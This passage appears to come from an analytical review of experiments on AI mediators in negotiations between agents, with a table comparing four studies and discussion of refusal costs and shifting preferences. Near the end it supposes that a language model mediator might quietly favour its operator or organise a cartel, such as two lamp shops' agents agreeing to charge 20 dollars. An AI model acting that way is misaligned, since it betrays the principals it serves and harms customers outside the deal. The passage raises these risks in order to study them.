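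It is easier to judge whether a mediator served the agents if the experiment compares mediation with direct talks, not only with no deal, and varies the mediator's objective while keeping the agents the same. It also helps to know whether an agent could refuse without losing much, and whether anyone counted the effects on people outside the deal.

The main experiments differ on the comparison and on the cost of refusing:

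| Study | Comparison | What a party gets if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Erdogan and colleagues | Direct talks in the same markets | No trade and no gain |
| Yang and Nyarko | Pairs who kept their own deals | The deal it already had |
| Hale and Gratch | Disputes with no mediator or a human one | Whatever it can still negotiate |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Agents acting alone, without talks | In the prisoner's dilemma, 1 instead of 2 if the other agent delegates |

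Yang and Nyarko's experiment does best on these two questions. Their mediator rarely changed the price and mostly looked for gains the parties had missed. But the instructions told participants that they were not competing with each other for the bonus. This probably made them more open to new terms than a buyer and seller with their own money at stake would be, and the experiment provides little evidence of how the mediator would handle a real conflict over price.

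Hale and Gratch's experiment shows that the parties' objectives can be hard to determine. They asked people to rank their preferences before and after a dispute, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. A mediator that perfectly served people's initial preferences might therefore disappoint them by the end. An agent with fixed written instructions avoids this problem, but its principal's preferences may still change.

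None of the four experiments varies the mediator's objective while keeping the agents the same. No published experiment appears to have done this with a language model mediator, or to have given one a stake in the deal, such as a commission. The closest comparison is the earlier test of a Pareto mediator against a punishing one, which used simple learning programs. Both mediators sought the highest total, so the test shows how the treatment of outsiders affects delegation, but not how the mediator's objective affects the split. It is unknown whether language model agents would accept $t = 4$ as readily as $t = 2$, or would notice if a mediator favoured its operator.

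None of the four accounts for harm to people outside the deal. A mediator could do well on the other three questions and still organise a cartel. Either lamp shop's agent could refuse a proposal to charge 20 dollars, but neither would want to, and the shops' customers could not veto it.
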